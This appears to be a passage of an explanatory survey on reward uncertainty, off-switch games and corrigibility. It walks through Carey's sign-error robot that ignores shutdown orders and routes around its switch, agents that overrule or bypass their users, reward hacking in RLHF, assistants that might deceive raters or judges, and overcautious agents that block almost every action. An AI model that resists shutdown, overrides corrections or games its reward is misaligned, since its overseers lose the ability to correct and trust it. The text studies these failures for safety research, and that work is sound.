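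Caution works much better if Rob has a theory in which the first reward is true and Alice is right 40% of the time. This theory predicts her proxies as well as any rival, so it stays on the committee if α is small enough. Rob then avoids whatever is harmful under either reward, even though he never finds out which is true. This is an advantage over averaging the two explanations when an agent can't tell them apart.

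But a broad enough committee also includes theories in which Alice always does the opposite of what she wants. Almost any useful action is then harmful under at least one theory, so Rob can do nothing. Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution first among their open problems.

They tested the tradeoff in a game with ten possible actions. A hidden list of ten zeros and ones determined the average payout of each action, and the agent gave all 1,024 possible lists equal probability at the start. A payout above a set limit caused an explosion that ended the game. Over 10,000 games of up to 25 rounds, a very small α prevented most explosions but also blocked almost every action, while an α close to 1 led to frequent explosions. Values in the middle did about as well as averaging the risk over the posterior. The true list was always among the candidates, so the experiment didn't test what happens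 when the prior leaves it out.

Bengio and colleagues also describe a case where more evidence can't help even if the prior includes the truth. Suppose the agent learns about harm from records. One theory predicts when harm occurs, and another predicts when someone records it. While the records are accurate, both theories make the same predictions, so their relative odds don't change. If the records fail, the data favour the theory about records. A small enough α is likely to keep both theories on the committee until then, so the agent can avoid tampering with the records, provided the correct theory counts tampering as harmful.

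One proposal for limiting excessive caution is to give the agent a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour. The agent would still have to assume that the mentor's behaviour is harmless, and it couldn't learn that just by watching.

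## Whether an uncertain agent stays open to correction when its model is wrong

If neither more evidence nor more caution reliably corrects an agent's model of people, then people have to be able to stop the agent. The off-switch theorem gave Rob a reason to wait for Alice's decision, but it assumed that she never makes a mistake. Suppose an action is worth either +10 or −10 to her, and she judges it wrongly 5% of the time. Let p be Rob's probability that the action is good. Acting at once is worth 20p − 10. If Rob waits, it gains 10 when the action is good and she approves it, and loses 10 when the action is bad and she approves it by mistake:

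0.95 × 10p − 0.05 × 10(1 − p) = 10p − 0.5

| Rob's confidence that the action is good | Act at once | Wait for Alice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 5.5 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 8.5 |
| 0.95 | 9 | 9 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.4 |

Rob stops waiting for Alice's answer once its confidence that the action is right passes 0.95, which is how often Alice is right. If Rob starts at 0.6, four pieces of evidence that each favour the action by two to one will raise its confidence above 0.95. Telling Rob her answer anyway wouldn't help, because at 0.99 a refusal lowers its confidence only to 0.84, so Rob would treat the refusal as a mistake and go ahead.

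Rob's calculation is the same whether its confidence comes from a good model or a faulty one. Suppose Rob misreads Alice and is 99% sure an action is good, when such actions are good only 60% of the time. Rob expects to gain 0.4 points by not waiting, but this loses Alice 3.5 points on average, because acting immediately yields 2 points and waiting would yield 5.5.

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) simulated a robot that inferred a human's reward from a series of her orders. The robot obeyed less as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were best for her. Milli and colleagues also proved that if the human sometimes errs, a robot with a correct model does better this way than one that obeys every order. For example, a self-driving car shouldn't let a child switch it to manual by accident.

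A robot with a wrong model could do worse than a blindly obedient one. This happened when its reward space lacked features that mattered to the human, which also made it less obedient than it should have been. Irrelevant extra features made it more obedient, and it still eventually learned the true reward. Milli and colleagues therefore advise designers to include too many features rather than too few.

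They also suggest a way to test whether the robot has the right features. The robot obeys its first ten orders whatever they are. For each one, it checks whether the reward it would infer from that order alone would have led it to the action the human asked for. If the robot has the right features, it should nearly always pass this check. If the check often fails, the robot keeps obeying. In simulations, this helped when features were missing and did no harm when they weren't.

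Ryan Carey pointed out in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that a robot can pass this test and still be broken. Suppose it can't tell two actions apart, and always performs the worse one when it means to do either. It sees Alice choose what looks like the same action every time, concludes that it predicts her perfectly, and stops deferring to her. Such a robot will never shut down if shutting down is the better of the two actions.

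### A robot with a sign error

Carey's main examples are small games in which programmers have made a mistake in the reward itself. In one, a robot can follow a safe plan, worth 1 to Alice, or a risky plan, which is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. Alice knows the risky plan's value and can give the robot orders. Nine robots in ten have the correct reward. The tenth has a sign error, so when the risky plan is worth −50, the robot adds 52 points instead of subtracting them and scores the plan at 54.

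| The robot's reward | The risky plan | Chance | What the robot does | Value to Alice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Good | 45% | Risky plan | 2 |
| Correct | Bad | 45% | Safe plan | 1 |
| Sign error | Good | 5% | Risky plan | 2 |
| Sign error | Bad | 5% | Risky plan | −50 |

Alice loses 2.5 points on average in the last row, whatever she orders. Even if everything else goes as well as it can, the game is worth −1.05 to her, so she would be better off without the robot.

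Carey then lets Alice order a shutdown, worth 0, after the robot has started the risky plan. The result in the last row doesn't change, because the faulty robot ignores her. It has the right probabilities for whether the plan is good, and it assumes that she gives the wrong order less than 1% of the time. But it has no doubt about the sign, and it believes that carrying on is worth either 2 or 54, both of which are better than shutting down.

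If programmers hard-code the robot to obey any shutdown order, Alice can order the safe plan and shut down any robot that starts the risky one. She gets 1 from each of the nine good robots and 0 from the faulty one, an average of 0.9.

That works until the robot finds a way to reach the end of the risky plan without passing through the state where the shutdown order takes effect. The faulty robot expects to gain by going round, so it does, and the 2.5-point loss returns. Carey tries two repairs:

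- **A large reward for shutting down.** The faulty robot now stops, but so does every good one, and Alice gets nothing.
- **Compensation.** The robot receives as much for shutting down as it expected from carrying on, an idea called utility indifference. If going round the switch costs the robot anything, it stays and lets Alice stop it. But if it can gain even slightly, perhaps by reusing the switch's parts, it goes round.

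Designers could try to make the robot exactly indifferent between avoiding the switch and leaving it alone, but then its reward wouldn't determine which it does. They could also have it ask Alice whenever it is indifferent. It would then have to ask her about every decision that affects the chance of shutdown, which defeats the purpose of having an autonomous robot.

A defender of reward uncertainty can reply that the faulty robot was too sure of its sign. Suppose it had given the correct sign a probability of 1%, and believed that 1% of the time Alice chooses at random between stopping it and letting it continue. A shutdown order would then be about 200 times as likely if the sign is wrong and the plan is bad as it is otherwise. One order would raise the probability of that case from 0.5% to 50%. Carrying on would then be worth about −11, so the robot would stop.

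This is a good reply to the sign error, because that error is now known. But Carey says a wrong prior or a wrong discount rate can cause the same problem, and that a robot would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter. No computer can do Bayesian reasoning over all possible worlds and values, so programmers will use shortcuts, which can also contain mistakes. In Freedman and Gleave's *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* (2022), Gleave gives a different defense of the researchers who proposed assistance games. As far as Gleave knows, they never thought they had solved the case Carey describes, and any method can fail if people implement it wrongly.

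### Why an agent might not want the answer

Carey's robot has a mistake in its reward, but Sven Neth's two objections apply even without a programming mistake. The first is that an agent might not value learning. Neth points out that the usual proof that free information is worth having assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update by Bayes' rule.

Designers may have reasons to build agents that break the first assumption. For example, suppose the worst-case planner that avoided lava faces the action worth +10 or −10. If the action is bad, waiting for Alice scores −0.5, because she may approve it by mistake. Switching off scores 0 either way, so the planner switches itself off without asking, even if it is 94% sure the action is good. Switching off is safe here, but a planner with no safe option might avoid information for the same reason. So planning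 cautiously and asking people, the two ways of making uncertainty useful, can conflict.

The second assumption is also hard to meet. In general, no known computer program can do exact Bayesian updating, or even approximate it, fast enough. A sophisticated agent would know that its updating might go wrong. Neth cites a proof that an agent with any such doubt will sometimes expect to do better by refusing free information. It is unclear how often this would happen in practice.

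Neth's second objection is that the agent may not be certain to learn people's actual preferences. In the hotel example, the booking could be worth anything from −10 to 90, booking at once is worth 40, and asking first is worth 40.5. If Alice's answer misrepresents her preference with probability ε, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε, so Rob books without asking once ε exceeds about 1.2%. People mishear each other, lie, and deceive themselves more often than that. If Rob is surer that Alice wants the hotel, an even smaller chance of a misleading answer is enough to make him book without asking.

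Rob might still listen to Alice. At an error rate of 2%, hearing her answer and then deciding for itself is worth 40 to Rob, the same as booking at once, because Rob would book regardless of her answer. Neth concludes that an incentive to learn from people isn't an incentive to defer to them. Deferring also means giving up the option to overrule their answer.

Neth accepts that ignoring Alice can be sensible if Rob has a reasonable prior. But people wanted the off switch so they wouldn't have to get the prior right, and whether Rob defers still depends on the prior. Designers could make Rob believe that people never send misleading signals, but Rob would be bad at any task that requires understanding people. The stakes may also be much higher than a hotel bill. Neth borrows an example from Russell in which an agent is confident in a plan that would stop climate change but permanently turn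 the sky orange, and goes ahead without asking.

Freedman and Gleave found that deference also weakens when the game lasts for many rounds. Suppose Rob has 100 rounds and two possible actions, one worth −1 and the other +1. It proposes the bad one, and Alice tells it to shut down. Rob learns that this action is bad but expects to do better by staying on and proposing the other. Letting Alice say "wait" as well as "shut down" solves this problem, because she would then choose "shut down" only if neither action was worth taking. But as plans get longer, people make more mistakes in judging them, and asking about every step takes too much of their time.

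They also note that the agents in their examples mostly paused or looked for more information, and were unlikely to carry out the plan Alice had rejected. They suggest studying how close to fully corrigible an agent has to be, since nobody would want a household robot that asks permission to pick up each mug. This is encouraging for agents that are uncertain in the right way, but it doesn't apply to Carey's robot, which carried out the rejected plan.

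### When each side knows something the other doesn't

In the original off-switch game, Alice knows everything relevant to the decision. A far more capable agent will usually know things she doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) studies the best joint policy when each side has private information, and finds that an assistant with a correct model may still bypass a perfectly rational user.

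In their example, an assistant has written code to delete some files. It knows whether the code suits the old or the new operating system, but only the user knows which system she has. All four combinations of code and system are equally likely. Old-style code gains 3 on the old system and loses 1 on the new one. New-style code gains 5 on the new system but crashes the old one, losing 5.

If the assistant always waits, the user can't tell which kind of code she is approving. Her best policy is to refuse on the old system, where approving would lose 1 on average, and approve on the new one, where it gains 2, for an overall average of 1. They do better if the assistant runs old-style code without asking, which gains 1 on average, and waits only with new-style code. She then approves new-style code on the new system and refuses it on the old one, which gains 2.5 on average. The overall average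 rises to 1.75.

One would naturally expect an agent to defer more to a better-informed user. A second version has three equally likely systems and two kinds of code.

| User's system | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the user can see only the first digit of her version number, the assistant should always wait for her approval. She approves on 2.0 and refuses otherwise, for an average payoff of 1. If she can see the whole number, the assistant should run code A without asking and wait only with code B, for an average of 4/3. Always waiting would then average only 7/6. Seeing the full number lets her refuse code B on 1.0 and approve it on 1.1, but to do this well she needs to know that the code is B. She can infer this from being asked, because the assistant asks only about code B.

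Communication has similarly mixed effects. If the assistant can tell the user everything it has observed, always deferring is again one of the best policies. If it can send only a limited number of messages, raising the limit can make it defer less. If the assistant knows everything the user knows, it never needs to defer. Garber and colleagues also consider a user who ignores what she could learn from the assistant's decision to ask. Giving her more information can make the outcome worse, so an assistant might have a reason to keep her less informed.

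The user is better off when the assistant bypasses her, by the measure used in these games. The researchers note that this measure may leave out some of what people want, and that they don't know how often such cases arise in practice. The results still make an agent's behaviour harder to interpret, because an assistant that skips a question may have worked out the best joint policy or may have a faulty model, and a user who lacks the assistant's information can't easily tell which.

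### When no move can correct the robot

If there is no off switch, Alice may be unable to steer a mistaken agent through her ordinary actions. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fisac show that this can happen even in a very simple task. A human and a robot take turns placing blocks to build one of two shapes. They have already placed one block on top of another, and each has one block left. The low shape needs both remaining blocks at the side, while the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. The human knows which shape she wants, and moves next.

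Suppose she wants the low shape, and the robot starts with a probability p that she does. The robot uses standard inverse reinforcement learning, so it assumes that she acts as she would if she were building alone. If she puts her block on top, the robot becomes sure that she wants the tall shape, and completes it. If she puts her block at the side, that is the only sensible move for the low shape but one of two equally good moves for the tall one. Bayes' rule gives

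P(low | side) = p / [p + ½(1 − p)] = 2p / (1 + p)

This is below one half whenever p is below 1/3. At p = 0.25, for example, the right move raises the robot's probability only to 40%. The robot then puts its block on top and builds the tall shape, so she gets the wrong shape whatever she does. Assuming that she is more rational doesn't help, because the formula already assumes that she never makes a mistake.

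To fix this, Lazarski and Fisac have the robot treat her move as a deliberate signal. The robot assumes she knows how a standard robot, which sometimes makes mistakes, would respond. If she wants the tall shape, she does better to put her block on top, because the standard robot will then be sure what to do next. If she wants the low shape, she does better to put it at the side. Since each shape now has its own move, the robot can infer from a block at the side that she wants the low shape, however unlikely it had thought that was.

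They prove that this gives the best possible result for tasks they call action-separable. In these tasks, every goal has at least one move that signals only that goal, and the human loses nothing by making that move. The robot can find the signals about as quickly as it could plan if it already knew the goal. They also assume that the human is perfectly rational and knows the robot's prior, and that her goal is one of those the robot considers.

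These conditions are demanding. With only "continue" and "shut down" to choose from, Alice could signal at most two goals in one step. Her signal also weakens if she is less rational. Suppose p is 0.25, and a correct block is worth 1 point and a wrong one −1. Suppose also that the standard robot she imagines follows the exponential rule with β = 1. If she follows the same rule with the same β, a block at the side leaves the real robot only 40% sure that she wants the low shape, no better than before. With a β of 3, it becomes 67% sure.

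### Whether to read actions as signals

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, warned against robots that expect to be taught. They call a human literal if she simply pursues her goal and pedagogic if she chooses her actions to teach the robot. A robot is literal or pedagogic depending on which kind of human it expects. They prove that in any game where both players share a reward, a literal robot with a pedagogic human does at least as well as a pedagogic robot with a literal human.

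The proof ranks three pairings of human and robot. A pedagogic human with a literal robot does at least as well as a literal human with a literal robot, because the pedagogic human adjusts her behaviour to suit that robot. The literal pair in turn does at least as well as a literal human with a pedagogic robot, because the literal robot is already the best response to a literal human.

They also tested both robots on data from 60 people, who moved around a grid where each of three colours of tile could be safe or dangerous. Some people just tried to score points, and others knew their moves would be used to teach someone else. The literal robot inferred the reward at least as accurately as the pedagogic one in both groups, although the difference among the teachers was not statistically significant. About 30% of the teachers behaved more like people who weren't teaching. Simulations suggested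 that this explained only part of the pedagogic robot's poor performance, so people also departed from the model in ways the researchers hadn't identified.

Lazarski and Fisac reply that a robot that treats actions as signals responds more to what the human does, however accurate its model, so she has more control over the result. To compare the two views in the block task, suppose a quarter of people want the low shape, and people who aren't signalling choose at random between moves that are equally good for their goal.

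| The robot | People who signal get the right shape | People who don't signal get the right shape |
|---|---|---|
| Expects ordinary behaviour | 75% | 75% |
| Expects deliberate signals | 100% | 62.5% |

The robot that expects ordinary behaviour always builds the tall shape. The other robot makes more mistakes with people who aren't signalling, because half of those who want the tall shape put their block at the side, but it does better overall if more than a third of people signal. For correction, though, the average matters less than whether someone who sees a mistake coming can prevent it. A person who wants the low shape can never do this with the first robot, but she can with the second if she knows the convention. The remedy is therefore more useful for trained operators than for the general public.

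### Shutdown that doesn't depend on the inferred reward

A robot that reads signals well still decides what they mean. Designers could instead make it obey a shutdown order regardless of what it has inferred. In the example at the start of this section, always waiting leaves Alice 0.4 points worse off per decision when Rob's 99% confidence is justified, and 3.5 points better off when Rob is right only 60% of the time. Waiting is better if more than about one in ten of Rob's confident judgements come from the faulty model. If the bad outcome is much worse than −10 and Rob's model doesn't recognise this, waiting is better even when the faulty model produces a far smaller share of those judgements.

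Carey recommends a small, simple shutdown module that can override the agent's actions and whose code people could check rigorously. The agent should have no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module, and a small incentive to keep it. These properties should hold even if the prior, the reward or the agent's list of possible actions is wrong. A shutdown switch always depends on some part of the system working, but checking one module is much easier than checking a whole model of human values. The module can supply the override by itself, but the incentives are harder to get right because they depend on the goals of the rest of the agent, as the robot that went around the switch showed.

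One way to supply them is to put obedience above the task. A finite bonus for obeying fails whenever the agent expects to gain more by carrying on, and a faulty reward function can make that expected gain arbitrarily large. Benavoli and colleagues therefore give the shutdown instruction strict priority over any gain on the task. The agent must also prefer to shut down only when the human asks it to. This avoids the problem with Carey's first repair, where the good robots switched themselves off too.

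*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) extends this approach to five separate scores. Deferring to people, keeping the switch available, telling the truth and avoiding large side effects all rank above the task. Nayebi proves that such an agent is corrigible in the off-switch game with private information and gives guarantees for games with several steps. Because the task reward ranks last, a sign error in it couldn't outweigh an order to stop.

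The agent still has to recognise the order and predict the effects of its actions. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, the switch counts as working if the agent would end up off after waiting and then receiving an "off" order. A robot that confuses two actions, like the one that passed the obedience test, could get that prediction wrong. Giving the switch strict priority over the task also causes trouble when nothing is certain. If one plan is a billionth more likely than another to keep the switch working, an agent with no tolerance for small differences must choose that plan, however much worse it is at the task. *The Veto Variable* (2026) still lists designing an agent that stays indifferent to correction as an unsolved problem.

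In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) doubts that such designs are worth the performance they lose. One design trains agents to have no preference between shorter and longer runs, so that they gain nothing by avoiding shutdown. In a grid where pressing a button gives the agent more time to collect coins, the agent presses it only about half the time, however many coins it could collect. Thorstad calls this loss of performance a safety tax.

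Thorstad also thinks that ordinary agents may be easier to stop than many researchers assume. An urgent request to shut down is evidence that carrying on would be disastrous, and any agent that cares about disasters should take that evidence into account. Thorstad gives the example of a pet dog that would rather keep whatever it has picked up on a walk, but drops it when asked. Thorstad argues that an agent that sometimes misunderstands people is very different from one that causes a catastrophe after they have emphatically told it to stop.

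An imperfect agent won't necessarily resist shutdown. Alice's alarm should stop an agent that is wrong about the world but understands people, but an agent that is wrong about people may misread the alarm too. Rob, at 99% confidence, took her refusal for a mistake, and Carey's robot gave her order no weight. Designers who could tell which kind of error their agent had would probably have corrected it already, which is a good reason to accept some safety tax for a switch that works in both cases.

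## How far the dispute applies to AI systems built by training

A programmer could print out Rob's candidate rewards, their probabilities and the rule that turns them into a plan. The leading AI systems contain no such list. Engineers make them by training, which adjusts the numbers inside a neural network until its outputs score well, and nobody writes down what the network should believe about its reward.

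To make a chatbot, engineers first train a network to predict text and then to imitate good answers. The next step is usually reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and engineers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer people prefer. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, the language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the language model close to a reference model, usually an earlier copy of itself.

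RLHF does contain a designer model. It assumes that people choose between answers A and B by the Bradley–Terry rule:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

where r is the reward model's score. This is the exponential rule from Alice's formula, with two options and a β of 1. But training normally looks for the single reward that best explains the comparisons. If two rewards explain them almost equally well, the reward model still gives each answer one number, with no record of the alternative.

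RLHF also has something that looks like Bayes' rule. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, explain that the ideal result of training gives each answer a probability proportional to

(its probability in the reference model) × exp(score / t)

where t is the strength of the penalty. The reference model takes the place of the prior, and the score takes the place of the evidence. But these are probabilities of answers. A language model can be unsure what to write without having any doubt about what people want.

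### The deep-learning objection

Rohin Shah's main reason for not working on assistance games is that training doesn't let engineers specify how the resulting program reasons. He describes training as a search through possible programs for one that scores well, and the program it finds does the intelligent work. To get the safety that an assistance game is meant to provide, that program would have to keep track of what it doesn't know about people's wishes and learn more by watching them. But engineers only constrain what it does on the training inputs. Many programs would do the same things on those inputs, and only some of them reason like an assistant that is unsure of its reward.

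Suppose an AI assistant always asks before it deletes a file. It may ask because it thinks its user might still want the file, or because it has learned only that raters like to see a question before a deletion. If every risky task in training involves deleting something, the assistant behaves the same way in either case. But if it then gets a task where the quickest method is to overwrite a file, it will ask only if its reason was that the user might still want the file.

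Engineers could add overwriting to the training tasks, but they would have to think of it first, as Alice would have had to think of lava. Shah says that trying to make training produce the right kind of program leads to the problems other alignment researchers already work on. He would be keener on assistance games if powerful AI seemed likely to come from explicit planning or search algorithms.

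His objection shows that theorems about uncertain agents don't automatically apply to trained ones, but it leaves open whether trained systems can behave like uncertain assistants. If training rewards an assistant for achieving a goal that is hidden from it, an assistant that infers what its user might want should score better than one that doesn't.

### An assistance game in Minecraft

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues at Berkeley, including Russell and Dragan, tried this in *AssistanceZero* (2025). They trained an assistant to help people build houses in a simplified version of Minecraft, a game about building with blocks. Only the person can see the plan of the house. Both score a point for each block that either of them places or removes correctly, and lose a point for each mistake. There are more than 10^400 possible houses, whereas earlier experiments with assistance games had fewer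 than 20 possible goals.

No computer could list that many candidates and update the probability of each. The researchers instead trained a network to predict, from everything that has happened so far, which type of block belongs at each location. These predictions form an approximate posterior over houses. The same network also predicts the person's next action, suggests actions for the assistant and estimates how well the game will go. A search procedure adapted from AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go, uses these predictions to simulate possible continuations and choose an action.

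Separating prediction from action was important. PPO, a standard training algorithm, had to learn both at once from a noisy score. Early in training, most of the blocks the assistant placed were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. Even the best PPO version built only 7% of the house when paired with a simulated person. AssistanceZero, which separates the two, built 27% and cut the person's building actions from 200 to 158.

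The simulated person is the designer model in this experiment. The researchers recorded 18 building sessions by five people and compared eight ways of imitating them. After five minutes, real people working alone had finished 42% of a house. Models that maximised reward had finished about 96%, and models that only copied the recordings had finished 18% at most. A model that combined copying with planning reached 44%, so the researchers used that one. Assistants trained with the reward-maximising models did worst when working with other simulated people, which supports the sceptics' view that an assistant trained with a poor model of the person will perform poorly.

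Laidlaw and colleagues then compared three ways of training an assistant. The first, like the pretraining of a language model, trained a network to predict a builder's next action without seeing the plan. The second trained that network further to imitate an expert human assistant. The third was AssistanceZero. All three assistants worked with the same simulated person.

| Training | Share of the house the assistant built | Person's building actions |
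|---|---|---|
| No assistant | – | 245 |
| Predicting builders | 2.3% | 240 |
| Imitating an expert assistant | 2.9% | 241 |
| Assistance game | 26.0% | 179 |

There was no full RLHF version, because raters would have had to judge single moves, such as a step to the left, without knowing what came next.

Sixteen people also tried the assistants. They rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, the imitator 1.7 and an expert human assistant 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when building alone. AssistanceZero also learned from corrections. When it had built the walls too high and the person broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

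This partly answers Lawrence Chan's complaint that nobody could calculate explicit probabilities for complicated tasks, because a network can approximate them well enough to be useful. The other difficulties hardly arise in this game. The test houses came from the same collection as the training houses, so the assistant could learn a suitable prior. The people could see exactly what they wanted, and no block had a value that everyone had overlooked.

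One result also fits Shah's objection. AssistanceZero did just as well when the researchers turned off the search and let the network choose actions directly. The search explicitly uses the predicted house to calculate which action to take. Without the search, the part of the network that chooses actions has only learned to imitate the search's choices, and there is no guarantee that it uses the prediction in an unfamiliar situation.

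Laidlaw and colleagues suggest extending the method to chatbots. One language model would play a person with a hidden task, and another would judge at the end of the conversation whether the assistant had completed it. They expect such an assistant to ask more clarifying questions, and to have less incentive to deceive the person, because the judge is given the real task. But the simulated person and the judge would both be trained models that make mistakes, and an assistant capable enough to fool the judge would have an incentive to do so.

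### Adding uncertainty to reward models

Other researchers keep RLHF and try to make the reward model indicate when its scores are uncertain. This becomes more important as training pushes harder for high scores. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the language model's answers then become less and less like the ones people compared, so the reward model has to score answers that its training data barely cover.

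*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) studies a simple case in which a language model writes many answers to a question and a reward model picks the one it scores highest. As the number of answers grows, accuracy first rises and then falls, because the reward model starts to pick wrong answers that it overrates. To prevent this, the researchers trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary answers to school maths questions. When the network predicts an answer's features badly, the answer is probably unfamiliar, and the method subtracts a penalty from the answer's score.

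They tested the penalty on new questions of the same kind, on harder maths, and on a set of reasoning problems that were mostly unlike its training data. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the method chose from 512 candidates.

| Questions | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| Harder maths (MATH-500) | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
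| Other reasoning (BigBench-Hard) | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

The penalty helped on all three, including the two it hadn't trained on. But the best method on those two was to ignore the reward model and choose the most familiar answer, which works when ordinary answers are fairly often right. In one of the paper's examples, the penalty demoted a long wrong answer from first place to 996th out of 1,000, probably because the answer didn't follow the requested format. A brilliant answer in an unusual form could also be passed over, as the pot of gold was in Lavaland.

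*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to inverse reward design. Its reward model describes each answer by a set of factors drawn from a language model. It keeps a probability distribution over how strongly each factor is present and how much it counts, with a prior that pushes most of these values towards zero. The researchers hoped this would stop the model relying on superficial clues such as an answer's length.

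With 40,000 training comparisons and a small language model, the new method predicted 74.2% of held-out preferences correctly, up from 68.8%. On two collections it hadn't trained on, accuracy rose from 70.3% to 83.6% and from 69.1% to 75.2%. On a test designed to expose length bias, the correlation between an answer's length and its score fell from 0.49 to 0.12. The method raised an already strong reward model's score on a standard benchmark only from 93.1 to 93.6. Although the two collections differ from the training data, people or existing models could still judge the answers in them.

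*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that gives each answer a range of plausible scores instead of a single score, so that training can give less weight to uncertain scores. On the half of the answers whose scores were least uncertain, the method explained 54.3%, 79.4% and 98.5% of the variation in the ratings in three data sets, compared with 52.7%, 77.0% and 95.5% for the best rival methods. But the experiments only measured predictions on fixed data and didn't train a language model with the new scores, so they don't support the paper's claim that the method reduces reward hacking. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the ranges may become unreliable if training takes the language model far from the data used to set them.

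### When uncertainty is a poor guide to error

All these methods need the reward model to be less certain where it is more wrong. Singha (2026) formalizes this in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* by assuming that the average error in the reward is at most some increasing function of the measured uncertainty. Singha's method reduced reward hacking by up to 93.6% in simulated grid worlds and control tasks, but the assumption can easily fail for language models. Suppose five reward models learn from raters who tend to prefer longer answers. All five will overrate a long, wrong answer, and because they agree, a penalty for disagreement won't correct the error.

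*Learning from World Feedback* (2026) advises developers to check any uncertainty signal against records of actual harm before relying on it. This is good advice for harms that have already happened, but an agent far smarter than its designers may cause harms that nobody has records of.

Uncertainty doesn't automatically make a system cautious either. Hahami and colleagues derive two ways of turning an uncertain score into a single number. Suppose the score follows a bell curve with mean 5 and standard deviation 2, and the parameter t is 1. The first derivation assumes an adversary chooses the reward within limits, and it gives 3. The second averages over the reward in the usual Bayesian way and gives 7, because exponentials give extra weight to high scores, so uncertainty raises the result. Designers have to choose the cautious version, which still depends on a good posterior.

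Some problems remain even with an explicit posterior over learned features. *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) infers the reward behind a language model's training by comparing the model's answers with those of an earlier version. A pretrained network supplies the features, so nobody has to list them. But the researchers still choose a bell-curve prior for the weights and use the Bradley–Terry rule as the designer model. If both answers in every pair contain the same amount of some feature, the comparisons provide no evidence about its weight, just as Alice's proxy provided none about lava.

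Bou and colleagues treat a narrowing posterior as a sign that they are resolving the ambiguity, but with their approximation every round of comparisons should narrow the posterior even if many of the labels are wrong, because each comparison adds precision whichever answer wins. Their other test is more convincing. They trained a language model on the inferred reward, and toxic answers fell about as much as with the original reward. They could run that test because they knew the original reward, which was the output of a toxicity classifier.

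### Whether a language model can supply the prior

Language models may still offer the best answer to the objection that nobody can write a good prior. They are trained on large amounts of text about what people ask for, enjoy, regret and complain about. Rob couldn't learn from Alice's proxy whether the new tiles were worth +10 or −10, but a language model's training text probably covers tiles that need time to set and people annoyed by footprints. The model could supply the link between new and familiar features that Alice would otherwise have to write. The cancellation result doesn't rule this out, because it concerns what Rob can learn from her proxy, and the training text is separate evidence.

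Some of the experiments support this hope. When Yu and colleagues built their penalty from a randomly initialised network instead of the reward model's learned features, accuracy on school maths with 512 answers never got above 74.9%, compared with 81.0% with the learned features. Learned features apparently help identify which answers to distrust. Duan and colleagues' method also did well on new collections with factors that nobody had written by hand.

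However, a language model learns to predict text, and what people write doesn't always reflect what they want. Inferring their wishes from their words requires a model of when they are sincere, well informed or showing off. Christiano's problem applies to sentences as well as actions, because an agent that could perfectly predict what people would write still wouldn't know which statements to trust. Text is also least informative about the futures that a far more capable agent might create, since nobody has lived in them.

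Training on ratings adds another distortion. Laidlaw and colleagues note that raters can be fooled into approving of unhelpful behaviour, which rewards deception. If engineers ask a chatbot what people would want, its answer partly reflects what raters liked to hear. They can't read the prior directly, because it is spread across the network's weights. Duan and colleagues used another language model, GPT-5, to describe what their most important factors meant.

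A learned prior is therefore also a proxy, and searching hard for high scores can exploit it like any other. On the reasoning problems in Yu and colleagues' experiment, the reward model chose correctly up to 17.3% of the time when it had fewer answers to pick from, but only 1.7% of the time when it had 512. The reward model was the same in both cases, but the larger set of answers was more likely to include one that it overrated.

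Knowing what people want also doesn't make a program act on it. In the Minecraft experiment, the network that predicted builders had learned a good deal about the houses people build, yet as an assistant it built only 2.3% of the house. That network was merely unhelpful, but a more capable program could understand people's wishes very well and use that understanding to get good ratings, if its training had selected for that.

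### Which objections carry over

The objection that people write all three ingredients by hand is much weaker for trained systems. Nobody has to list the penalties for grass or decide whether to record terrain as colours. The Minecraft network gives every type of block at least a tiny probability at every location, so it doesn't rule out any house. But designers also have no list to check for omissions.

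The objections about the designer model carry over almost unchanged to trained systems. Bradley–Terry is a rule that people chose, and it treats raters' mistakes as random. If raters consistently favour answers that sound confident, more of their ratings will count as stronger evidence that people want confident answers. If raters can't tell correct answers from answers that only look correct to them, their comparisons can't show which of the two people want. This may be the case most of the time for work that only a far smarter system can check.

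Cautious planning has the same limits as before. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) plan for the worst true reward that still correlates with the proxy in situations that familiar behaviour reaches. The correlation doesn't limit how bad the true reward could be elsewhere.

Fully updated deference is harder to apply to trained systems. Yudkowsky's argument assumes an agent that has a posterior over rewards, maximises its expected reward and foresees what it will eventually conclude. A trained system may do none of these things, so neither his conclusion that it will resist shutdown nor the off-switch theorem's conclusion that it will accept shutdown necessarily applies. It might stop when told to because raters rewarded obedience, but behave differently in a situation they never rated.

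Carey's separate shutdown module doesn't need a posterior, so engineers could attach such a module to a trained system. But removing any incentive to get around the module would be even harder than in Carey's examples, where programmers could at least write the robot's reward. The engineers of a trained system choose the scores it receives during training, and then have to find out what kind of program those scores produced.
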